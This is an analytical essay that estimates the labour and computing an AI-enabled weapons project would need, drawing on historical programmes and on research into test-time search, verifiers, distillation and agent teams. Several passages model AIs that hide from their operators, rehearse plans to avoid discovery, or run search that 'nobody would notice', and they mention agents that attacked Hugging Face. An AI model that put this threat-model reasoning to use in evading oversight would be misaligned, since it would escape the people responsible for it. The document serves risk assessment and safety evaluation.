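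The official total was three person-years, although the three physicists' assignments to the project added up to more than six years. The difference fits a State Department notice that they worked on it part-time. They could also have finished sooner. They chose the harder of two known types of bomb, partly because they found it a more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about speed.

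Livermore considered the experiment a success. After the final briefing there, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson remembered hearing that the explosion would have been of the same order as Hiroshima. But nobody built the bomb, and the published files omit most of the design and the main conclusions. The Nuclear Museum says it is undetermined whether the design would have worked.

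The physicists only had to design a weapon on paper, not obtain the nuclear material, build a factory or assemble the weapon. An appendix to their report estimated that a country making five to ten bombs a year would also need plants to produce the material, which would cost about $60 million. Running the plants would cost about $10 million a year, including pay for several hundred people. The National Security Archive still considers access to nuclear material the main barrier to building a bomb.

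The three physicists were also more able than most. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank thought not, because Livermore hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A model would have to be very capable to replace them, however many copies of it were running.

The experiment supports the view that a few people can be enough to design a known weapon, but it doesn't show that a few could have invented the bomb. Los Alamos had more physicists with more experience, including some of the best in the world, but they didn't know whether a bomb was possible. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden knew that it was, and could read two decades of published research that Los Alamos didn't have.

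Selden, who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, thought decades afterwards that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. An AI might help with the technical skill, but the resources include fissile material, which design work can't supply.

### Research in person-years

Person-years are a better measure than headcount for comparison with AI, because a headcount doesn't show how long people stayed or which of them did research. A person-year is the work one person does in a year. Rough estimates are possible for Los Alamos and Roodeplaat.

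Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, about 2.3 years before the war ended. If 2,000 people had worked there throughout, they would have put in 4,600 person-years. The laboratory grew over time, and if its staff had risen steadily from zero to 2,000, the total would be half that, or 2,300. Both figures overstate the research done there, because the staff included people in other jobs, but they leave out research for the project at universities and in industry.

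Roodeplaat opened in November 1982. Its managers and workers bought it 8.8 years later, in August 1991, after the government had cancelled its research contracts. If it had 43 professionals throughout, they would have worked about 380 person-years in total, or about 190 if their number grew steadily from zero to 43.

| Research | Assumption | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | official total | 3 |
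| Roodeplaat | 43 professionals for 8.8 years, or half that | 190–380 |
| Los Alamos | 2,000 people for 2.3 years, or half that | 2,300–4,600 |

The figure for weapons research at Roodeplaat was probably below this range, because the company also had commercial projects and attracted scientists partly by letting them spend much of their time on their own work. Delta G's research effort is harder to estimate because its 120 employees included production staff. Even if all of them had done research from its opening in April 1982 until its sale in August 1991, they would have added only about 1,100 person-years.

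The Manhattan Project as a whole took more than 200,000 person-years, if its 485,000 workers stayed about six months on average. That average follows from the assumption in Wellerstein's calculation that the project replaced about 17% of its workers each month. Los Alamos would account for only 1% or 2% of the total person-years.

These estimates lower the number of AIs that would seem to be needed, judging by past programmes. If one instance did the work of one researcher at the same pace, 4,600 instances could do the 4,600 researcher-years of work in the upper estimate for Los Alamos in a year. That is far below the hundreds of millions of AIs in Karnofsky's argument, though the number of chips would depend on how much computation each researcher's work took. A year might still be too short, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

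### What else the staff were doing

The plants at Hanford and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, account for most of the Manhattan Project's size. Construction peaked early in 1944, and running the plants then became the main job. Employment began to fall sharply in September 1945, when more than 10,000 people left, many of them plant operators at Oak Ridge. An AI without robots could have planned this work or checked the accounts, but it couldn't have built the plants.

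Published knowledge does little to reduce labour of this kind. The Soviet Union knew that a bomb was possible and had stolen information about the American design. Yet Wellerstein has seen estimates that its bomb project used about 600,000 people, slightly more than the American project had hired by August 1945. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of work, but they suggest that this prior knowledge doesn't remove the need for factories. The Nth Country physicists needed so few person-years because they already knew that a bomb was possible and didn't have to build factories.

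Official headcounts also miss people who worked for a programme without belonging to it. UN inspectors found more than 200 foreign suppliers of important technology, equipment and materials for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. About 80 branches of foreign banks handled the payments. Only some of the suppliers knew what their goods were for.

Iraq's reliance on outside help was also a weakness. When export controls made equipment harder to buy in the late 1980s, Iraq used chains of middlemen and false documents. The biological programme failed to buy some of the production equipment it wanted and took most of it from other facilities instead. Extra researchers would not have solved this problem, nor would extra AIs unless they were better at deceiving suppliers.

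### Labour lost to secrecy and bad management

Some programmes were large because they used people inefficiently. In the Soviet programme, scientists had to pass four levels of access before they learned about particular weapons projects and some of the links between them. Managers told newcomers not to talk to researchers in neighbouring laboratories. Few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute, so a scientist might not know that someone nearby had already solved the same problem.

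For decades, Soviet leaders backed Trofim Lysenko, an agricultural scientist who rejected genetics and helped to silence its defenders. According to Smithson, this badly weakened Soviet biology, including the weapons programme. Soviet workers in general had also learned to falsify production records to appear to meet impossible targets.

Project Coast had fewer people but similar problems. Its head, Wouter Basson, was supposed to bring the scientists' proposals to a committee of senior officials, but the committee met only once a year, mostly to discuss money, and its members lacked the knowledge to judge the research. The scientists weren't supposed to know what colleagues on other projects were doing, and some who testified at Basson's trial had never heard of the working group in which they were meant to plan their research. Gould and Folb caution that officials may have understated what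 they knew, because admitting more could have exposed them to blame.

Iraq put a handful of people in charge of its programme, which made decisions quick but not necessarily good. In late 1990, with war approaching, the head of the programme ordered a rush to adapt chemical weapons for biological use. UN inspectors later judged that Iraq was still years away from solving important technical problems. The programme had people, money and Saddam Hussein's personal interest, but not enough time to learn.

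A well-run project could probably have done the same work with fewer people, so past headcounts may overstate what an AI project would need. But some causes of waste would affect AIs too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face duplicated work even though they could freely post messages to one another. AIs hiding from their operators would have to limit their messages, as Soviet scientists did, and would lose some of the benefit of their numbers.

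The staff numbers of past programmes could also understate the labour a future weapon would take, because governments gave those programmes land, legal protection, police and the use of existing industries. An AI acting alone, or a criminal group with an AI, would have to replace this support or find a weapon that didn't need it. The numbers therefore provide neither a minimum nor a maximum for that labour.

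### Knowledge that people can't write down

Even a well-managed team may fail because it lacks what researchers call tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people don't, or can't, fully put into words. Frank raised this after the Nth Country Experiment. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. Many people after the war had instead believed that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper.

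Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, has made the fullest case that the need for tacit knowledge makes biological weapons hard to develop. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's. It argues that they rarely achieved as much as their spending would suggest, because expertise was hard to build up and even harder to transfer.

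Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) describe the book's two kinds of tacit knowledge in their review, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. People could put the first kind into words, but usually pass it on only through direct contact. The second kind is too complex or unconscious to explain, and others learn it by working alongside an expert for a long time. Laboratory staff also change written procedures as they work, and seldom record the changes. In one civilian example, a research team spent ten years preparing an influenza experiment and four years carrying it out, then reported it in an eight-page article.

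According to the book, the United States and the Soviet Union both suffered long delays and repeated failures when they transferred work between sites or teams. Aum Shinrikyo also lost practical knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. In each case, the programme kept its documents but disrupted the group of people who knew how to use them.

This argument makes headcounts less useful as benchmarks. Ten people who have worked together for years may succeed where 100 newcomers with the same instructions would fail. The argument also weakens the idea that a small covert project could avoid the problems of a large one. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) finds that the same obstacles held back the smaller programmes, and that secrecy makes these obstacles worse because people can't share what they learn.

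The Nth Country Experiment may be a poor guide to biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that nuclear materials behave predictably, while living things change and respond to how people handle them. Physicists can calculate much of a design before anyone builds it, but biologists rely more on colleagues who have already made the same mistakes.

However, there are only five historical cases, and each programme had several problems at once, so they can't show how high the barrier is for everyone. Iraq was short of time as well as skill, and the American programme had low priority and was repeatedly reorganised. The Soviet Union had many of the same problems but still produced biological agents in very large quantities, which suggests that the need for tacit knowledge can slow a programme down without stopping it.

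### Whether an AI could teach the missing skill

A model could, however, give a beginner the kind of help an experienced colleague would. It could answer questions at each step, examine photographs of a failed experiment and suggest what to try next. Its training data might include thousands of accounts of similar failures, including remarks in theses and online discussions that never appear in journal articles.

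George Mason University (2024) summarised an interview in which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that new technologies, including AI, don't remove the expertise barrier, because they create problems that take new expertise to deal with. Someone who receives a design from a computer program still has to know whether to trust it and what to do when it fails.

That interview came before OpenAI's o1 and the far more capable models that followed, so it is weak evidence about what models can teach now. But the argument depends only partly on how capable the model is. A technique that nobody has written down won't be in the model's training text, although the model might work it out from the results.

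AI tutoring should help most with the first kind of tacit knowledge, which experts could explain if asked. A patient tutor that is available all day removes much of the need to meet an expert. Tutoring should help less with skills that depend on touch or long practice, because the beginner still has to repeat the work, though good feedback might reduce the number of attempts.

A model might also reduce some of the organisational barriers. It could read every team's notes and flag when two groups were working on the same problem, without revealing one group's work to the other. It could record small changes to procedures, so that less knowledge was lost when someone left. It could have supervised Project Coast's research more closely than the project's committee did. However, staff would still have to report their failures honestly, and people who fear their superiors often don't.

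Written biology tests of a model can't settle how much its tutoring helps, because they measure knowledge already put into words. A trial would need to compare beginners who do harmless laboratory work with a model's help to similar beginners who have only books and the internet. It should measure whether they finish the work and get a sound result, since a confident beginner with a good written plan may still fail in the laboratory. Even a large benefit in such a trial would apply to individual skills, while most of the failures Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes happened when organisations had to combine the skills of many people.

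## How extra computation at run time makes a small model stronger

The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment were hard to replace because they were unusually able, and thirty weaker ones might not have produced a better design. A weaker AI model, however, can sometimes find an answer beyond its usual ability by working on a problem for longer or trying it many times. This inference-time search needs extra computation, so it uses some or all of the chips that a smaller model saves.

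Developers use extra computation at run time to strengthen a small model in three main ways, which they often combine. They let the model reason for longer, let it make many attempts and choose among them, or guide it through a tree of partial answers.

### Longer reasoning

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it can do little computation on a problem if it answers immediately. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it does more computation and can use earlier steps in later ones. This lets it split the problem into parts and go back to correct mistakes. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 learn to do this during training.

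In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a simple method in which a model repeatedly revises its answer. They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on series of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it learned to correct itself. In use, the model saw its four latest answers and wrote another. Its accuracy kept improving, even over longer series than it had seen in training. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so Snell and colleagues chose the final answer from the whole series instead of taking the last.

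Longer reasoning doesn't help every model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On the harder problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time when its reasoning was long and 22% when it was short. DeepSeek-R1 did better when its reasoning was short, at 61% compared with 48%. Agarwal and colleagues think the difference comes from how developers trained the models. Long reasoning may also be a sign that a model is already failing to solve the problem, in which case cutting it short would not produce a right answer.

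### Many attempts

A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A user can collect many answers and take the most common one. If a verifier is available, using it to choose an answer works better. A verifier is any test that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, such as a proof checker or a program's test suite. For problems without such a test, developers often train a second model to score the answers, and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

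Separate attempts can run in parallel, so with enough chips a hundred take about as long as one. A chain of reasoning, however, has to be generated token by token. A user in a hurry therefore needs many instances for repeated attempts but a fast instance for long reasoning, even when the total computation is the same.

### Guided tree search

Many wrong answers go wrong early, and finishing them wastes computation. Guided search avoids some of this waste by scoring partial answers. Snell and colleagues used a method called beam search, which with a budget of 16 would work like this:

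1. The model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. A scoring model estimates how likely each step is to lead to a correct solution.
3. The program keeps the best four and discards the others.
4. The model writes four continuations of each, making 16 again, and the program returns to the second step until the solutions are complete.

To train the scoring model, Snell and colleagues had PaLM 2 finish the solution several times from each step and recorded how often it succeeded.

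Checking each step as the model writes it can greatly reduce the computation needed to solve a problem. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt would succeed once in 1,024 tries on average, so the model would write about 10,000 steps before succeeding. If a perfect test checked every step, the model would need an average of two tries per step, or about 20 steps altogether. Real scoring models are far from perfect, so the reduction is smaller in practice.

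Game programs, which have used tree search for decades, show how search and learned judgement can substitute for each other. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions per second. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recounts that DeepMind's AlphaGo examined orders of magnitude fewer and still played Go better than any human, because its neural networks picked out the promising moves.

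*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which search produced recognisable pictures from a text description without a model trained to generate them. The program tried image tokens, turned each partial sequence into a picture and kept the sequences whose pictures best matched the text according to a separate scoring model. This worked only with a type of token in which the first few give a rough version of the whole picture. Ordinary tokens fill in the picture patch by patch, so early scores predict the final picture poorly.

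### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Attempts | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.01% |
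|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

For the price of those 100 attempts, the user could instead make one call to a model that costs 100 times as much. If the expensive model succeeds more than 63% of the time, it is the better use of a fixed budget. But a user with a verifier can stop at the first success, so the cheap model would make only 63 attempts on average. A user willing to continue until something works should compare cost per attempt divided by *p*, which is 100 units for the cheap model and 111 for an expensive one that succeeds 90% of the time. If the cheap model's chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would cost 1,000 units, and the expensive model would be a much better choice.

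These calculations apply to a single problem. Across a set of problems, the average chance of success can overstate how much repeated attempts help. If a model has a 2% chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is 1%. But 100 attempts at each problem would solve only 43% of them, and no number of attempts would solve more than half.

In practice, difficulty varies more smoothly than that. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that each tenfold increase in the number of attempts often adds about the same number of percentage points to the share of problems a model solves at least once. This pattern held over a ten-thousandfold range of attempts. A likely reason is that each increase brings more of the harder problems within reach.

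### Early measurements

The clearest early measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes to play Hex, using the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero. Jones saved copies at many points in training and had a selection of them play on a nine-by-nine board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

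Each tenfold increase in training computation let a player reach the same strength with about 15 times less search, and each tenfold increase in search could replace about a sevenfold increase in training. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same gain in strength, and suggested that search can replace training because it has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position that might arise.

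Hex has fixed rules and a definite winner, so the figure need not hold for language. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied several techniques in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists their estimates. Tree search could reduce training computation by a factor of up to about 40 by using 40 times as much computation for inference. Where answers take little computation to check, repeated attempts could reduce training computation by a factor of up to 1,000, but would require a million times as much for inference. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that a developer could train with a tenth of the computation by using 10 to 100 times as much at run time.

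Snell and colleagues tested the exchange on a language model, using 500 questions from a standard set of school competition mathematics. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by having the small model try each one 2,048 times. They then compared the small model, given extra computation at run time, with a model about 14 times larger that answered once.

The small model often won on easy and intermediate questions. How much extra computation it received depended on how much each model would be used. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and inference about 2. If *X* is the number of training tokens and *Y* the number of tokens the larger model would write in its lifetime, both models have the same total cost when the small one uses

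14 + 39*X*/*Y*

times its normal computation per answer. If *X* and *Y* are equal, the multiple is 53. For a model that answers few questions, with *Y* a tenth of *X*, it is 404, because the small model's cheaper training pays for a great deal of search. With heavy use, the multiple falls towards 14. Under heavy use, Snell and colleagues found that extra search remained the better choice only on easier questions, and that a larger model was better for hard ones.

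Someone who downloads a model hasn't paid to train it, so the saving on training is irrelevant to them. If both models are available, the small one can use only 14 times its normal computation before it needs more than the large one. The favourable results for light use therefore apply mostly to developers deciding what to train.

### Later results

Extra computation at run time soon let small models match models much more than 14 times their size on some tests. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with the right search method, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on competition mathematics, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The best method depended on the model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the question. The smallest model could write about 400 answers with the computation the largest would use to write one of the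 same length, though scoring the answers also uses computation. These problems have short, definite answers, which suit search unusually well.

Agarwal and colleagues got much worse results from beam search. On their mathematics and science questions, a wider search either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Their version had no trained verifier to score partial answers and instead kept those to which the model assigned the highest probability. A model may assign high probability to a wrong answer. The difference between the two results suggests that much of the benefit of search comes from the verifier.

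All these experiments tested how best to run existing models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts at each problem. It fixes separate compute budgets for training and inference. A model with *N* parameters making *k* attempts uses 2*Nk* floating-point operations per token, so halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts the inference budget allows.

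The researchers fitted their formulas to 106 saved models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. The formulas predicted that much smaller models, trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would do best. The researchers then compared real models with the same budgets on eight simple tasks, and a small model did best on all eight. On one set of simple reasoning questions, the inference budget allowed a model with 37 million parameters about 27 attempts and a model with 901 million only one. The small model solved 58% of the questions in at least one attempt, and the large model solved 18%.

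The test favours repeated attempts because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect verifier that uses no compute. All the models tested were also tiny by current standards. But developers have been moving towards smaller models anyway, since they are cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that new models shrink by about half every 15 months relative to the size implied by the usual ratio.

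Ruiloba Portilla also used public test results to measure how much run-time computation can replace training computation in recent models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The post gives this difference as 1.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 25, but the two counts differ by a factor of about 14. This comparison is less reliable than Jones's experiment because the models come from different companies and many of their training figures are estimates.

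Two models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much computation to train as gpt-oss-20b, and it scored higher on every test at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. Ruiloba Portilla found more broadly that larger models tend to benefit more from extra reasoning on harder tests, where someone with a small model would most want to catch up.

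### Ord's rule

Toby Ord summarises the earlier measurements with the rule of thumb that multiplying computation per task by 10 helps a model as much as multiplying its pre-training computation by 10^0.7, or about 5. The exponent of 0.7 is near the middle of the range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord draws from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson in the essay for Forethought. Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 1.4 corresponds to an exponent of 0.71, and the token counts behind that figure correspond to 0.86.

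The rule also gives the amount of search that would make up for a given shortfall in training. When the shortfall is large, a small difference in the rate at which search substitutes for training changes that amount a lot.

| Shortfall in training computation | Extra inference if the rate is 0.5 | If it is 0.7 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 times | 27 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 10,000 times | 720 times | 100 times |
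| 1,000 times | 1 million times | 19,000 times | 1,000 times |

These multiples are relative to the small model's own normal use, which takes little computation. If developers keep the same ratio of training text to parameters, a model trained with 100 times less computation has ten times fewer parameters and needs a tenth as much computation per token. To match the larger model at the middle rate, it would then use about 72 times as much computation per answer. With 1,000 times less training computation, it would use about 610 times as much.

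The 1-billion-parameter model did far better on mathematics than the rule predicts, but the rule may greatly overestimate the gains on other tasks. Ord expects the greatest benefit on tasks that have an objective check, need methodical reasoning, or take people a long time.

### Problems that more attempts don't solve

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero, more attempts don't help. Snell and colleagues found that no search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of their questions with up to 256 attempts. They had chosen mathematics partly because the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and the difficulty lay in using it. Search is unlikely to help with a task that depends on a fact the model never learned, unless the model can work the fact out or look it up. All copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so extra attempts may repeat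 the same mistake.

A very small model may have many such gaps. Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and colleagues suggesting that below a certain size, models can't learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity.

A tiny chance of success is hard to distinguish from none. If a model has a 0.1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a safety test with 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker making 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Developers who test whether a model is dangerous therefore have to give it a realistic amount of computation. Ord notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires them to take run-time computation into account.

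Extra reasoning also stops helping at some point. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* estimates that training and inference can replace each other over a range of a few powers of ten in many cases. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off or fell once models used more than a certain number of tokens, though that number has tended to rise. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, and its score did not level off. The two models were trained differently, so search alone can't account for the improvement.

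These limits weaken Ord's example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with nearly 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the effect is real but probably smaller, since getting past a plateau takes more training. The post doesn't cover repeated attempts with a good verifier, which might improve performance further.

### Tests that pass wrong answers

A verifier that makes occasional mistakes can spoil a search that depends on rare successes. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and all of them pass. Of the 9,900 wrong attempts, 99 also pass, so about half of the 199 accepted answers are wrong.

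In general, if the test accepts every right answer and a share *f* of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more attempts produce more accepted answers without raising the share that are right. If *p* falls to 0.1%, only 9% of the accepted answers are right. To be 99% sure that an accepted answer is right when *p* is 1%, the user needs a test that passes only about one wrong answer in 10,000. Repeating the same test doesn't help if it passes the same wrong answers every time.

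Search can make the problem worse by finding solutions that the verifier scores too highly. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. On easy questions, beam search became less accurate as it used more computation. Lookahead search, which explores several steps ahead before scoring each one, was the most powerful search method but generally did worst with the same amount of computation.

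In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) used a simplified statistical model to study how extra attempts affect error when a judge evaluates them. When the judge is close to the truth, more attempts always reduce the error. When it is far from the truth, attempts beyond an optimal number increase the error. They saw the same pattern when one small language model judged another's answers to school mathematics problems. In the statistical model, extra attempts also helped less as the task became harder.

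A computer can test proofs and software, but biological designs need laboratory experiments, so the number of designs a model can try depends on laboratory capacity rather than the number of chips. A small model that searches extensively is therefore a more plausible danger in cryptography or software than in biology.

### Plans with only one chance

Repeated attempts also require that failure costs nothing but computation. An attacker who fails against a real target may alert its defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the attacker, which ends the campaign. The chance of ever succeeding is then

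0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10)

or about 9%. A hundred attempts without any risk of exposure would have given 63%.

When an action can't be repeated, search can help only before the model acts. The model can compare thousands of plans and rehearse the best in a simulation. The simulation acts as a verifier, so its errors limit how much this helps. If 1% of plans would work and the simulation wrongly approves 1% of the rest, an approved plan has about an even chance of working. That is much better than 1%, but an AI that had to avoid discovery might still find the risk too high. People's reactions are particularly hard to simulate, so plans that depend on deceiving or persuading many people gain less from rehearsal than plans that depend on machines.

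### The size of the computing job

Getting a single answer can take a modest amount of computation. If a small model uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP per attempt, one H100 at full capacity could make ten million attempts in about 23 days. That would be enough for a problem the model solves a few times in ten million attempts. Real systems would take several times longer, but a small group could still afford the job, and probably nobody would notice.

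Regular use is a different matter. A project that needed a thousand such answers a day would occupy more than 20,000 H100s. With a larger model that solved each problem in one try for the same 2 × 10^14 FLOP, it would need a fraction of one chip. Whoever relies on search to replace a better model turns a small program into a large computing job, made up of many instances working on the same question. (Agents that divide a task among themselves are a separate case.)

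Ord roughly estimates in his essay that a model like GPT-4, trained on 10^13 tokens and writing 1,000 tokens per answer, uses more computation in service than in training once it has given about ten billion answers. If every answer used 100 times as many tokens, it would pass that point after 100 million answers.

### Training the result into a new model

Distillation can reduce the computation that search requires at run time. A developer trains a model on answers that a stronger model, or the same model with search, has already found. The new model learns to give such answers with less search or none.

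Suppose a developer makes 100 attempts at each of a million practice problems, keeps the successes and trains the model on them until it solves similar problems in one try. The search takes 100 million attempts, and the trained model then needs 99 fewer attempts on each later problem. Leaving aside the computation used for training, the attempts saved match those spent on the search after about a million problems, which a company with millions of users may reach in less than a day.

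AlphaGo Zero repeated this cycle of learning to predict the results of its own search. In each round, the network played 25,000 games against itself, and what it learned made its search stronger in the next round. After 36 hours, the program was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It kept improving for 40 days, over 29 million games, which Ord takes to mean about 1,160 rounds.

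Ord was unsure in 2025 whether language models could improve in the same way. The process might stop producing gains after a few rounds, need a larger model for each round, or work only in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a developer can check the answers. If a wrong answer passed the check, the model would be trained on it, so weak verifiers do harm here too.

A single round of distillation works to some extent. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of the best large ones, and also train models to reason more briefly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about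 threefold, and the figures don't show how much of the gain came from distillation.

Distilled models can also be weaker than their test scores suggest. Epoch AI describes heavily distilled models as more brittle and expects that below some size, no amount of distillation will produce a good general agent. In Agarwal and colleagues' results for short reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was nearly as accurate as the original on easier problems, at 92% against 95%, but scored only 33% on harder ones, against 61%.

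Distillation shifts some of the need for chips from the person using a small model to its developer. The developer runs the search and trains the model, possibly months before anyone misuses it, and this work looks like ordinary research. Someone who later downloads the model gets part of the benefit of that search without running it, but would still need to run their own search for problems harder than those the model had learned to solve.

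## What more agents and faster agents add

Many agents can attempt the same problem separately, or they can divide a large task and build on one another's results. A developer can finish a divided task sooner by adding agents or by making each one think faster. Adding agents helps only with work they can share. Extra speed shortens all the thinking, including steps that have to happen in order, but neither change makes a slow experiment run faster.

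### Amdahl's law

The standard formula for the benefit of extra workers, Amdahl's law, comes from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose one agent would take one unit of time to do a whole project, and let *s* be the share of the work that *N* agents can split evenly. The rest takes 1 − *s*, however many agents there are, and the shared part takes *s*/*N*. The team therefore finishes sooner by a factor of

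speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*N*)

If agents can split 95% of a 100-day project, 1,000 of them finish the shared part in a little over two hours. The other five days of work still take five days, so the whole project goes only about 20 times faster.

| Agents | *s* = 50% | *s* = 95% | *s* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times faster | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 17 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 20 | 500 |
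| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 20 | 999 |

The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *s*), which is 20 when *s* is 95%. Nineteen agents already achieve half of that. Most of the 1,000 agents would be idle for most of the five days, but idle agents write no tokens. In this formula, a bigger team needs more chips at its busiest moment but uses no more computation in total.

Real projects rarely divide into one part that agents can share and one that they can't. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. However many agents work on the task, it takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps. Chai scores the simulated teams by the share of steps they finish and by the value of the best step they reach. The share of steps finished matters more for an execution-type catastrophe, and the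 value of the best step matters more for a design-type catastrophe.

### Duplicated work and coordination

Amdahl's law assumes that agents never repeat one another's work and spend no time organising themselves. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why the first assumption fails in research. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery add only one. Copies of a model are especially likely to duplicate discoveries because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

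Coordination can make a larger team slower. Suppose that agents can split 95% of a project, and that each agent adds 0.01% of the time one agent would need for the whole project in messages, meetings and merging results. The fastest team then has about 100 agents and works about 14 times as fast as one agent. A team of 1,000 works less than seven times as fast as one agent.

*Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports Toby Ord's estimate of the combined effect of these drawbacks. Ord finds that ten agents achieve as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. In general, *N* agents achieve as much as one agent with *N*^*λ* times the tokens, where *λ* is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists use a similar quantity, the "stepping on toes" parameter, for human researchers. In Ord's example, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well,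 but could in theory finish in half the time.

Ord's range gives the following figures for larger teams doing a fixed amount of work:

| Agents | Times faster | Times as many tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| 100 | 9–25 | 4–11 |
| 10,000 | 81–625 | 16–123 |

The last row is correct only if the pattern holds far beyond small teams, which is uncertain. But the direction of the pattern matters for detection, because a project that uses many agents to save time needs more tokens and more total computation than one that does the same work more slowly with fewer agents.

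Some teams of agents do worse than a single agent. 虎嗅网's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes a study in which several agents improved results by 80.8% on some tasks and worsened them by 70% on others. Teams were much less likely to help once a single agent already succeeded about 45% of the time. Errors also multiplied by a factor of up to 17.2 when agents worked independently, and about 4.4 when a central checker reviewed their work.

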